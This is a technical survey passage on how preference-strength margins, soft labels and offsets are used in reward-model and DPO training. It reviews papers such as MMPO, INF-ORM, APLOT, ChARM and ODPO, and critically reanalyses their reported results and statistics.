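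Cui and colleagues also asked three students to judge 400 pairs as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 picks winners about as well as a student does. The test did not measure how much better the winner was, which a margin depends on.

### Margin Matching Preference Optimization

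Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the rating difference m into a soft label:

target probability = σ(γ · m)

The constant γ sets how quickly the target approaches 1 as the difference grows. Kim and colleagues used the same formula for reward models and for DPO, where the reward gap is computed from the language model's probabilities. For GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, which they describe as running from 1 to 10, they set γ to 0.5 for reward models, 1.1 for DPO with their larger language models, and 2.2 for DPO with the smallest one.

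| Rating difference | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 73% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Kim and colleagues tuned γ for accuracy on held-out data, and its value depends on the size of the language model. The targets are therefore not estimates of how many people would agree with GPT-4, which would not depend on that size. The formula replaces a separate target for each grade with a single number, but developers still have to search for it.

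For reward models, they used RewardBench to compare the soft labels with the plain loss. Their overall score includes a fifth category, made up of test pairs from older preference datasets.

| Parameters | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Plain | 63.6 | 94.4 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| 2 billion | Soft labels | 65.7 | 96.1 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
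| 7 billion | Plain | 73.3 | 96.9 | 64.7 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| 7 billion | Soft labels | 74.6 | 96.1 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

The overall gains are 2.1 and 1.3 points, but the results vary by category. On Reasoning, the soft labels raised the small model's score by 4.5 points and lowered the larger model's by 6.1. Only Safety improved clearly at both sizes.

Kim and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses to each MT Bench question, where GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. With the small model, the plain loss did better with 16 responses to pick from (5.15 against 5.07) and with 64 (5.19 against 5.11), while the soft labels did better with 256 (5.28 against 5.16). Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that soft labels make a reward model harder to exploit. The explanation is plausible, because picking from a larger set favours responses that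 the reward model overrates, but the differences are only about a tenth of a point.

For DPO, they tested two kinds of ratings. In addition to UltraFeedback, they used SHP, a dataset of replies to Reddit posts, where a response's rating is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The table gives MT Bench scores:

| Training data | Language model | Before preference training | Plain DPO | DPO with soft labels |
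|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| UltraFeedback | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | n/a | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| SHP | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| SHP | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are too small to trust, given the noise that another experiment in the paper suggests. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4 rated both responses equally and repeated plain DPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, its score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Removing tied pairs should have done little harm, but the drop is more than three times the 0.13-point gain from soft labels. They also reported the checkpoint with the highest MT Bench score for each method, which increases the role of chance.

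The gains on SHP are much larger, and plain DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse. But most of the improvement doesn't require soft labels. When Kim and colleagues trained with plain DPO only on pairs that differed by more than five votes, the model scored 7.08, which is four fifths of the way from 6.49 to 7.23. With γ = 0.3, the value they chose for this model, a difference of two votes gives a target of 65% and a difference of ten gives 95%. A quarter of the pairs differ by at least 27 votes, so their targets are practically 1 and their loss is practically the plain one. The soft labels therefore mainly reduce the influence of the closest pairs, much as filtering them out does.

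Raw vote differences are also a crude rating. One SHP pair has net votes of 142 and 140, and the formula gives it the same target as a pair with 4 and 2. The second pair had far fewer voters, but one reply has twice the net votes of the other.

Better evidence for the soft labels comes from calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy. On the older preference datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model's average mismatch was 20 percentage points with plain DPO and 10 with soft labels. The plain DPO model was overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others, so rescaling its reward gaps by one constant would probably not have made it as well calibrated as the soft-label model.

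### GPT-4o's grades in INF-ORM

Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, had an AI judge grade each pair directly instead of rating the responses separately. For each pair in Liu and colleagues' dataset of about 80,000, they asked GPT-4o how much better the chosen answer was than the rejected one. "Slightly better" counted as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3. The scale had no value for pairs whose chosen answer was actually worse, so mislabeled pairs still received a weight of at least 1.

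Yang and colleagues first used the values 1, 2 and 3 in NVIDIA's scaled loss, then changed them to 1, 3 and 10. They report better performance with the new values but give no figures for the difference. If the three grades were equally common, this change would raise the "much better" pairs' share of the total weight from 50% to 71%.

These numbers multiply the loss, although they are easy to mistake for margins. When the score gap is 10, the model already gives the chosen answer a probability above 99.99%. A margin of 10 would still push the scores apart with a force of 0.50 at that gap, while a weight of 10 has almost no effect. The weight mainly affects pairs that the model ranks wrongly, where the push approaches 10.

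The finished model, INF-ORM, scored 95.1 on RewardBench and led the public ranking in December 2024. Yang and colleagues made it by averaging two models that scored 94.3 and 94.4. Before averaging, those models scored about the same as Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same pairs without grades and scored 94.3. The grades are not the only difference between the two projects, because INF-ORM also has 70 billion parameters and an extra layer before its output.

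### Do rating differences match direct comparisons?

NVIDIA's raters scored each response in HelpSteer2 and also compared the two responses to each prompt, so their answers can be used to test whether the difference between two ratings reflects preference strength. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the graded preference.

Much of this correlation could come from agreement about which response is better. If two measures always favoured the same response but each picked a strength of 1, 2 or 3 at random, their correlation would still be 0.86. The strengths in the data also tend to match. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% came with a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4, and 58.0% of the slight ones came with a difference of 1. But the raters gave their preferences and helpfulness ratings in the same task, so they may have kept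 them consistent on purpose.

Rating differences are least informative about close pairs. Subtraction gives every pair with equal ratings a strength of zero, but NVIDIA's raters consistently preferred one response in nearly half of those pairs. NVIDIA suggests that people have different expectations when they rate a single response than when they compare two. In early experiments, it found preferences derived from ratings "comparatively lackluster" for training.

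NVIDIA later replaced its graded comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings and trained with the scaled loss again. The four RewardBench category scores averaged 92.9, compared with 93.7 for the graded comparisons. Training had started from a model that already predicted those same ratings and scored 93.0, and three of its four category scores did not change. This is good evidence that the derived pairs added nothing to ratings the model had already learned, but weaker evidence about a reward model that learns from such pairs alone.

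Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons independently. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, in separate requests, compared them in pairs, with "equal" as a third option. People did the same for a smaller sample. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into verdicts and checked them against the comparisons:

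| | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that ratings and comparisons disagree in about 60% of cases. Far more of these disagreements involve a tie than opposite winners. But agreement is only slightly above chance, which would produce matching verdicts in 38% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 33% of people's. Cohen's kappa is therefore only 0.06 and 0.11. When both methods named a winner, it was the same one in 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 66% of people's. If the comparisons are taken as correct, using the rating differences as margins would have widened the gap in the wrong direction for about a third of those pairs.

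For people, this disagreement may have little to do with the difference between rating and comparing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side answered "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the people's column of the table in the same way gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Switching between rating and comparing therefore changed people's verdicts about as much as asking someone else would have.

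Ratings of a single response also varied. One person's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, so a one-point difference between two responses is no larger than the usual disagreement about one of them. All the responses came from the same model, which made close pairs common. The inconsistent verdicts were concentrated in closer pairs. UltraFeedback's responses came from models as different as Pythia-12B and GPT-4, so its rating differences probably match direct comparisons better.

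The choice between ratings and comparisons can affect a reward model's evaluation as well as its training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then compared the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. The rating-trained model's picks won 39.2% of the time and the comparison-trained model's won 45.1%, up from 33.9% without selection. When people rated the responses separately, the improvement was 5.0 points for the rating-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. With only 553 test prompts, the 5.9-point difference in the first test is about two standard errors, and the 0.7-point difference in the second is negligible. Still, a developer who evaluates only by comparisons may underestimate what a model learned from ratings.

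### Clustered scores and finer ratings

AI judges tend to use a narrow part of the scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most of Bansal and colleagues' responses 5 or 6 out of 7 and gave fewer than 5% of them a 7, a score people gave often. As a result, it rated both responses equally in 57.4% of pairs, compared with 40.8% for people. Developers now use much newer judges, whose share of ties may differ, but any judge that gives most responses one of two scores will produce many ties.

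A judge's token probabilities can break these ties. Before a language model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 6, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 5 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 5.4 and 5.1, a difference of 0.3.

Repeated sampling estimates the same averages but takes more computation. In this example, the judge would have to rate each response about 15 times before a difference of 0.3 reached two standard errors. If the judge writes out its reasons first, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, the digit probabilities depend on the reasons it happened to write. Repeated sampling also averages over different reasons, which a single set of probabilities can't do. Neither method removes the judge's consistent biases.

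*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains the digit probabilities on preference data. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.4% on four reward model tests, compared with 67.8% for an untrained AI judge that gives discrete scores. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of finer scores, because the training and the underlying language models also differ. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 74.2%, slightly higher than the 72-billion-parameter version at 73.1%.

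### Order and length

Rating responses one at a time avoids the effect of their order, which can be large when a model reads both together. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, a reward model that picks the better of two responses. On one set of human preferences, it was right 72.0% of the time when the preferred response came first and 38.8% when it came second. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites estimates of 25% to 75% for the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude as judges, compared with about 5% for its own raters.

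To deal with order effects, Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped. Some of those ties therefore reflect inconsistent judgments rather than equally good responses. UltraFeedback shows four responses in one prompt, which may bring order effects back into the ratings.

Separate ratings offer no such protection against a preference for long answers. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable length preference in GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings or comparisons, but they capped the responses at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour certain lengths and styles.

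Such a bias does more damage when developers use the size of the difference. Suppose a judge adds one point to the longer response in every pair. A longer response that should win by two points then wins by three, and a shorter one that should win by two wins by one. The winner is right in both cases, so the plain loss is unaffected. With Kim and colleagues' formula and γ = 0.5, the target should be 73% for both pairs, but it becomes 82% when the longer response wins and 62% when the shorter one does. The reward model then learns to favour length from pairs that the judge ranked correctly.

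## Margins estimated without asking for strength

Most preference datasets record only which response won. A developer who wants margins for such data has to estimate the strength of each preference afterwards. Some methods take the estimate from a reward model's own scores, and others from simulated votes or from the time a rater took to decide. Most of the papers report better results than with the plain loss, but few of the experiments separate the effect of the margin from other changes. Margins taken from a reward model's scores are also affected by that model's mistakes, a problem that human grades don't have.

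### Strength from ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons, after holding out a tenth of it. All ten models saw the same pairs, in different random orders. The strength of a preference is the average of their reward gaps:

μ̂ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

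The standard deviation of the gaps measures how much the gap varies between models. In one pair, the chosen response refuses to give a singer's home address and the rejected one provides it, and the average gap is 9.16. In another, the two responses are almost the same question about running, and the average is 0.003. A pair about study tips has an average of −5.86, which means the models scored the response that the rater rejected well above the chosen one. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on them.

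To check these values, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs. It agreed with the original choice on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The average gap predicts well whether GPT-4 would make the same choice, but it can be too large. A gap of 9.16 implies 99.99% agreement, whereas the gap that matches 95.6% agreement is 3.1.

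They then sorted the training pairs into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about 50% of the time. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful for training.

This doesn't prove the original labels were mistakes, because pairs that contradict the dataset's general pattern will teach a model the opposite pattern even if they come from raters with unusual but sincere tastes.

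The highest tenth did not produce the best model either. Training loss on it fell quickly to zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Label smoothing, which they call soft labels, keeps the loss above zero and helped considerably on this tenth. The margin alone helped only a little, but combining it with label smoothing worked particularly well.

### What the ensemble's margin did

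The margin for each pair is its average gap, so the loss is −log σ(Δ − μ̂). (The published formula subtracts μ̂ after taking the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. This is presumably a misplaced bracket.)

Unlike margins from human grades, μ̂ can be negative, so it can also filter out pairs. For example, a margin of −5.86 for the study-tips pair would cut the push at Δ = 0 from 0.50 to 0.003, which practically removes the pair from training.

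Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss with four variants: adding the margin, reversing the labels of pairs they judged to be mislabelled, reversing those labels and adding the margin, and adding the margin with label smoothing for negative-strength pairs. On the original held-out labels, the plain loss and the margin alone did best. On GPT-4's labels, both fluctuated, while the three variants that changed the labels were steadier and better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the plain loss and the margin alone overfit the noise in the human labels. That is plausible, but these two methods, which left the human labels unchanged, did best on the only test based entirely on human choices.

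The results of PPO training also favour changing the labels over adding a margin. Without a penalty for drift, the language model drifted rapidly and erratically late in training when its reward model was trained with the plain loss or the margin alone. With the other three reward models, drift grew steadily. GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. All four variants did clearly better than the plain loss on the harmful prompts, but less so on the ordinary ones.

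### The average gap in a batch

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, avoid the cost of extra reward models. They use the average reward gap in the current training batch as the margin, and apply it only to pairs whose gap is below that average:

loss = −log σ(Δ − average gap) if Δ is below the average, and −log σ(Δ) otherwise

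In a batch with gaps of −1, 0, 1 and 4, the average is 1. The margin raises the push on the first pair from 0.73 to 0.88 and on the second from 0.50 to 0.73, while the other two keep the plain loss. Under this rule, the push drops abruptly at the average. If the average is 3, a pair just below it gets a push of 0.50 and a pair just above it gets 0.05.

Qin and colleagues tested five models on six preference datasets. The table gives accuracy on Anthropic's HH dataset and the average gain on the other five.

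| Model | HH, plain loss | HH, batch margin | Average gain on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 58.9% | 65.2% | 1.2 points |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 69.4% | 70.0% | 0.5 points |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 67.6% | 68.5% | 0.9 points |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.4% | 68.7% | 1.3 points |
| Llama, 7 billion | 71.7% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |

Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations, by one point on average. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance. On one dataset with 952 test pairs, for example, the standard error is about 1.4 points. But random variation in the choice of test pairs would rarely produce gains in all 30. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came from a model whose accuracy with the plain loss was unusually low. All the models used the same learning rate, which may not have suited that one.

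The experiment didn't include a constant margin for comparison, so it can't show whether the batch average matters. In a separate test by Qin and colleagues, margins based on GPT-4's strength grades raised accuracy on HH from 60.8% to 61.7%. Most of the gains from the batch average, which needs no grades, were about the same size.

### Margins from optimal transport

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want the largest margins for pairs that the reward model finds hard to tell apart. They compare every chosen response i in a batch with every rejected response j, including those for other prompts, and assign each combination a cost:

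cost(i, j) = 0.5 · similarity(i, j) + 0.5 · (1 − σ(Δᵢⱼ))

Similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of the two responses are, and Δᵢⱼ is the score of i minus the score of j. The cost is high when the responses are similar or the chosen one doesn't score clearly higher.

The next step is optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. Each of the N chosen responses starts with a weight of 1/N, which the method distributes among the rejected responses. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from i to j, the margin is

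mᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · cost(i, j)

The transport step partly undermines the cost as a measure of difficulty. A high cost marks a hard comparison, but the transport plan minimizes total cost and so tends to put less weight on high-cost matches. Suppose a batch has two pairs with costs of 0.8 and 0.6, and each chosen response has a cost of 0.4 with the other pair's rejected response. Under Li and colleagues' settings, about 95% of the weight goes to the other pair's response, and the margins are 0.21 and 0.20, nearly equal even though the pairs differ in difficulty.

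The published formula also implies very small margins. Since the weights for each chosen response add up to 1/N and no cost exceeds 1, no margin can exceed 1/N. With the batch size of 128 that Li and colleagues list, the largest possible margin is 0.008, which would raise the push at Δ = 0 from 0.500 to 0.502. A margin that small could hardly explain the reported gains. The code may compute margins over smaller batches or scale them differently.

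The main results come from a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs:

| Test | Plain loss | Constant margin of 1 | APLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 68.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| MT Bench human judgments | 69.1% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 66.1% | 74.1% |

Li and colleagues took the first two columns from an earlier paper, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, so other differences in training could account for part of the gap. In a fairer comparison, using 8 billion parameters and Liu and colleagues' data, APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of Liu and colleagues' own model of that size. Training that model further with APLOT raised its score to 94.4, but Li and colleagues did not try further training with the plain loss.

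They also used their reward model to train a language model with PPO. It averaged 58.6 on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 56.9 for a model trained with Liu and colleagues' reward model. A 6.1-point lead on a single coding test accounts for about two fifths of the difference.

### Margins from the model's own predictions of text

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it can still estimate how likely a piece of text is. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use this ability to set margins for a reward model that judges role-play. Their Act-Adaptive Margin is

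M = log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to writing each response. They reason that a model that would itself write the better response understands the character well, so its judgment deserves more confidence. They add a small text-prediction loss, with a weight of 0.01, so that training on preferences doesn't destroy the model's ability to write.

As published, the formula sums the log-probabilities of the tokens, which makes the margin depend heavily on length. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −2. A chosen response of 150 tokens and a rejected one of 100 give M = −300 + 200 = −100, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If the shorter response is chosen instead, M is 100 and the pair's effect stays close to its maximum. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

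Fang and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter reward models for two qualities, with fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs each. The table gives average agreement with human choices on characters that were in the training data and characters that were not:

| Training method | Knowledge of the character | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
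| Margin and text-prediction loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| The same, with more data selected by the model | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The margin alone added 8.5 and 6.4 points, far more than Meta gained from human grades. But the plain-loss models were barely better than guessing on new characters, at 50.8% and 52.0%. In the role-play test in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the plain loss reached 70.4%, only 0.6 points behind the margin loss. That test used different data, but the contrast suggests that Fang and colleagues' baseline was unusually weak.

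They found smaller gains on general tasks, using Liu and colleagues' data:

| Loss | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| Margins chosen by GPT-4o | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Act-Adaptive Margin | 90.5 | 68.1 |

This comparison doesn't include a model trained with the text-prediction loss but no margin. Such a loss can help by itself. In earlier results that Li and colleagues cite, adding a text-prediction loss to the plain loss raised accuracy on HHH Alignment from 70.3% to 78.7%.

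### Simulated disagreement between users

Padmakumar and colleagues set the margin to their measure of agreement, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. They simulated the votes by sampling ten judgments of each training pair from Llama 3 70B.

The margin ignores which response the simulated voters preferred. If a person chose A and all ten simulated voters chose B, the margin is 1 and training pushes A's reward above B's more strongly. A signed margin of −1 would instead reduce the influence of a label that all the voters rejected.

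Ten samples from one language model are also a poor substitute for ten people, because they reflect the model's uncertainty, which may differ from the range of opinion among users. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models capture this range.

To test the method, three people estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On pairs from the four training datasets, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.734 to 0.749. On pairs from two other datasets, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. With only 50 pairs in the second group, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.12, so the gain could be due to chance. Padmakumar and colleagues also tuned the learning rate of their own model, while the comparison model was an existing one they had downloaded.

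A margin is an odd choice for this goal because a margin of zero on a contested pair leaves the plain loss unchanged, whereas a soft label equal to the vote share would limit the gap between the two rewards.

### Response time

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. Recording decision times costs almost nothing and adds no work for raters.

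But the time a rater takes also depends on reading speed, the length of the responses and interruptions. One rater may need two minutes to read a pair of long essays and then find the choice obvious, while another may choose between two short jokes in ten seconds with hardly any preference. A formula based only on time, with larger margins for faster choices, would give the jokes the larger margin.

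*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, compares response times only within groups of similar judgments. It uses the order of the times rather than their values, and trains the reward model to give wider gaps to preferences ranked as stronger, so it needs no assumption about how many seconds correspond to a given gap. However, its response-time experiments used simulated times, and its language-model experiments used agreement between annotators instead. The results support learning from a ranking, but they don't establish how well real response times measure preference strength for AI responses.

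### How a model's margins can repeat its errors

The danger of letting a model set its own margins can be worked out exactly for signed margins, such as the ensemble's average gap. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B, and let μ be the margin when A wins and −μ the margin when B wins. With Δ as A's score minus B's, the average loss is

−p · log σ(Δ − μ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−(Δ − μ))

This is the plain loss with Δ − μ in place of Δ, so the best gap is

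Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) + μ

The new model learns the reward gap implied by the votes plus the gap estimated by the old ensemble. Suppose longer answers win 60% of comparisons, and the ensemble has correctly learned a gap of 0.41 in their favour. With that gap as the margin, the new model learns a gap of 0.81, which implies that longer answers should win 69% of the time. Using the new gap as the margin for another round would raise the implied win rate to 77%, although the votes haven't changed.

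If the ensemble's score gap were right for every pair, using it as the margin would only double the scale of the scores. Any error in the gap carries over in full to the new model. For the Act-Adaptive Margin, the added term is the difference in log-probability, so the reward model tends to give higher scores to text to which it assigns high probability. In practice, limited data and a single training pass can keep the gaps from reaching these values.

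Averaging ten models doesn't remove errors they share. Wang and colleagues' models differed only in the order of their training data, so all ten could learn the same preference for length and agree closely, and the low standard deviation would then look like certainty. Training the ensemble on one half of the data and using it to set margins for the other half would stop models from scoring pairs they had trained on, but it wouldn't remove biases common to both halves.

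Fang and colleagues tested repeatedly training a model using its own confidence. They added the margin to the reward gap and used the total to select new training pairs from unlabelled data. With 2,250 human-labelled pairs to start, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. With 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. They suggest the model had overfitted to noisy data.

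Evaluation can be circular too. Li and colleagues tested APLOT by having it pick the best of up to 405 responses, and scored the picks with Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter reward model. The scores of APLOT's picks kept rising as the number of responses grew, while those of several other methods levelled off or declined. But the scoring model was trained on the dataset APLOT's training pairs came from, so it may share APLOT's mistakes.

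### Large margins for hard or easy pairs

Human grades give the largest margins to pairs with an obvious winner. Some of the estimated margins do the opposite:

| Source of the margin | When the margin is large |
|---|---|
| Human strength grades | The rater sees a large difference |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models strongly favour the chosen response |
| Fang and colleagues | The model finds the chosen response more likely |
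| Padmakumar and colleagues | Simulated voters agree with one another |
| Qin and colleagues | The margin applies only if the gap is below the batch average |
| Li and colleagues | The responses are similar or the reward gap is small |

One approach sets a large margin for easy pairs, which makes the reward gap reflect the strength of the preference. The other sets a large margin for hard pairs to direct training toward comparisons the model hasn't yet learned. There is no reason to expect its final reward gaps to match how much better one response is.

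The right choice depends on why a pair is hard. If one proof is correct and the other has a subtle error, the label is reliable and the model needs to learn more from it. If two answers are equally good, the label is nearly random. If the rater made a mistake, extra training on the pair teaches the model the wrong answer. The reward gap can be small or negative in all three cases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart.

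If GPT-4's labels are correct, about 46% of the pairs with near-zero strength in Wang and colleagues' data are mislabeled. If a margin adds the same extra push to each of these pairs, about nine tenths of that push cancels out. Among the pairs with the lowest strength, about 84% are mislabeled, so the extra push mostly goes in the wrong direction. Margins for easy pairs avoid this problem, but they apply the extra push to comparisons that the model can often already rank.

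Qin and colleagues' method nevertheless improved accuracy on the same Anthropic data. One reason may be that many pairs below the average gap still have correct labels. Another is that a margin adds little when the gap is very negative. Their test also used the original human labels, so a model would score higher by reproducing the raters' habitual mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested robustness by adding 20% random label noise to 20,000 training pairs. Average accuracy on three tests was 72.4% with the plain loss, 74.0% with a constant margin and 76.2% with APLOT. Most of the gain came from HHH Alignment. The reported scores on that test are consistent with only 192 pairs, which would give a standard error of about three points. On Unified Feedback, APLOT scored 0.3 points higher than the plain loss. Random noise also affects obvious pairs as often as close ones, whereas human raters probably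 make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which APLOT is designed to emphasise.

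## Margins and offsets in direct preference optimization

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, has no separate reward model, so any margin has to go into the language model's own loss as an offset. Models trained with an offset usually win more head-to-head comparisons than models trained with plain DPO. A constant offset, which carries no information about preference strength, produces part of this gain. Few experiments check how much of the rest comes from extra training or from letting the model move further from its starting point.

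### The reward inside a language model

Reinforcement learning looks for the language model that maximises average reward minus β times the drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, start from the exact solution to this problem. For a given prompt, the best model gives each response y the probability

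π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO then puts the model in training, π, in place of π*. The implicit reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), and the reward gap is

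Δ = β · (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response)

The DPO loss is the plain loss, −log σ(Δ), applied to this gap. Adding an offset m changes it to −log σ(Δ − m). As in a reward model, minimizing this loss widens the gap, and the gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude σ(m − Δ).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the offset is 1. The push falls to half its maximum when Δ = 1, so the two log-ratios must differ by 10. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times its value under the reference model. Small changes per token can produce this difference, because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's probability by 2.5% in the chosen response and lower it by 2.5% in the rejected one.

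The same offset requires a smaller difference in the log-ratios when β is larger. At β = 0.5, an offset of 1 requires a difference of only 2.

### Offsets from score differences

Amini and colleagues call their method ODPO. It sets the offset from the scores of the two responses:

m = α · f(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The function f rises with the difference, and α controls the strength of the offset. The loss can be justified by adding Gumbel noise to each implicit reward. The probability that the preferred response's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than m is then σ(Δ − m). This matches the ordinal regression interpretation of the margin loss, in which σ(Δ − m) is the probability that a preference has at least a given grade.

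In their main experiments, α is 1 and f is the logarithm. For a score difference of d, the loss becomes

−log σ(Δ − log d) = log(1 + d · e^−Δ)

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so this offset also weakens the push on close pairs:

| Score difference d | Offset | Push at the start of training (Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
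| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews. A sentiment classifier scored negative reviews from 0 to 0.5 and positive ones from 1.5 to 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, so their gradient weight at the start of training was at most 0.33. For reviews with opposite sentiments, it was between 0.50 and 0.67. The offset therefore reduced the influence of close pairs more than it increased that of clear ones.

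The experiments set β to 0.5 and measured the reward and the drift from the reference model. The table also includes SLiC, an older method with a constant margin.

| Training pairs | SLiC: reward, drift | DPO: reward, drift | ODPO: reward, drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.81, 3.56 | 0.83, 4.13 | 0.87, 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.85, 209.42 | 0.86, 32.32 | 0.89, 18.73 |

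ODPO had the highest reward at every dataset size, and its 90% confidence intervals for reward don't overlap with DPO's. Its drift was also lower on average, though the intervals for drift overlap. Amini and colleagues then repeated the training with 14 values of β and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and drift. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs, about two thirds did.

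A second experiment aimed to make GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO. That is a large change for 1,000 extra pairs, so individual runs may vary a lot.

Only the third experiment used human judgments, which were ratings of Reddit post summaries on a seven-point scale. The offset was the logarithm of the difference between two ratings, so pairs that differed by one point had an offset of zero and kept the plain DPO loss. GPT-4 compared the ODPO and DPO models on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so only one is clearly above 50%. The average, 53.6%, would be 1.6 standard errors above 50% even if the five tests were independent.

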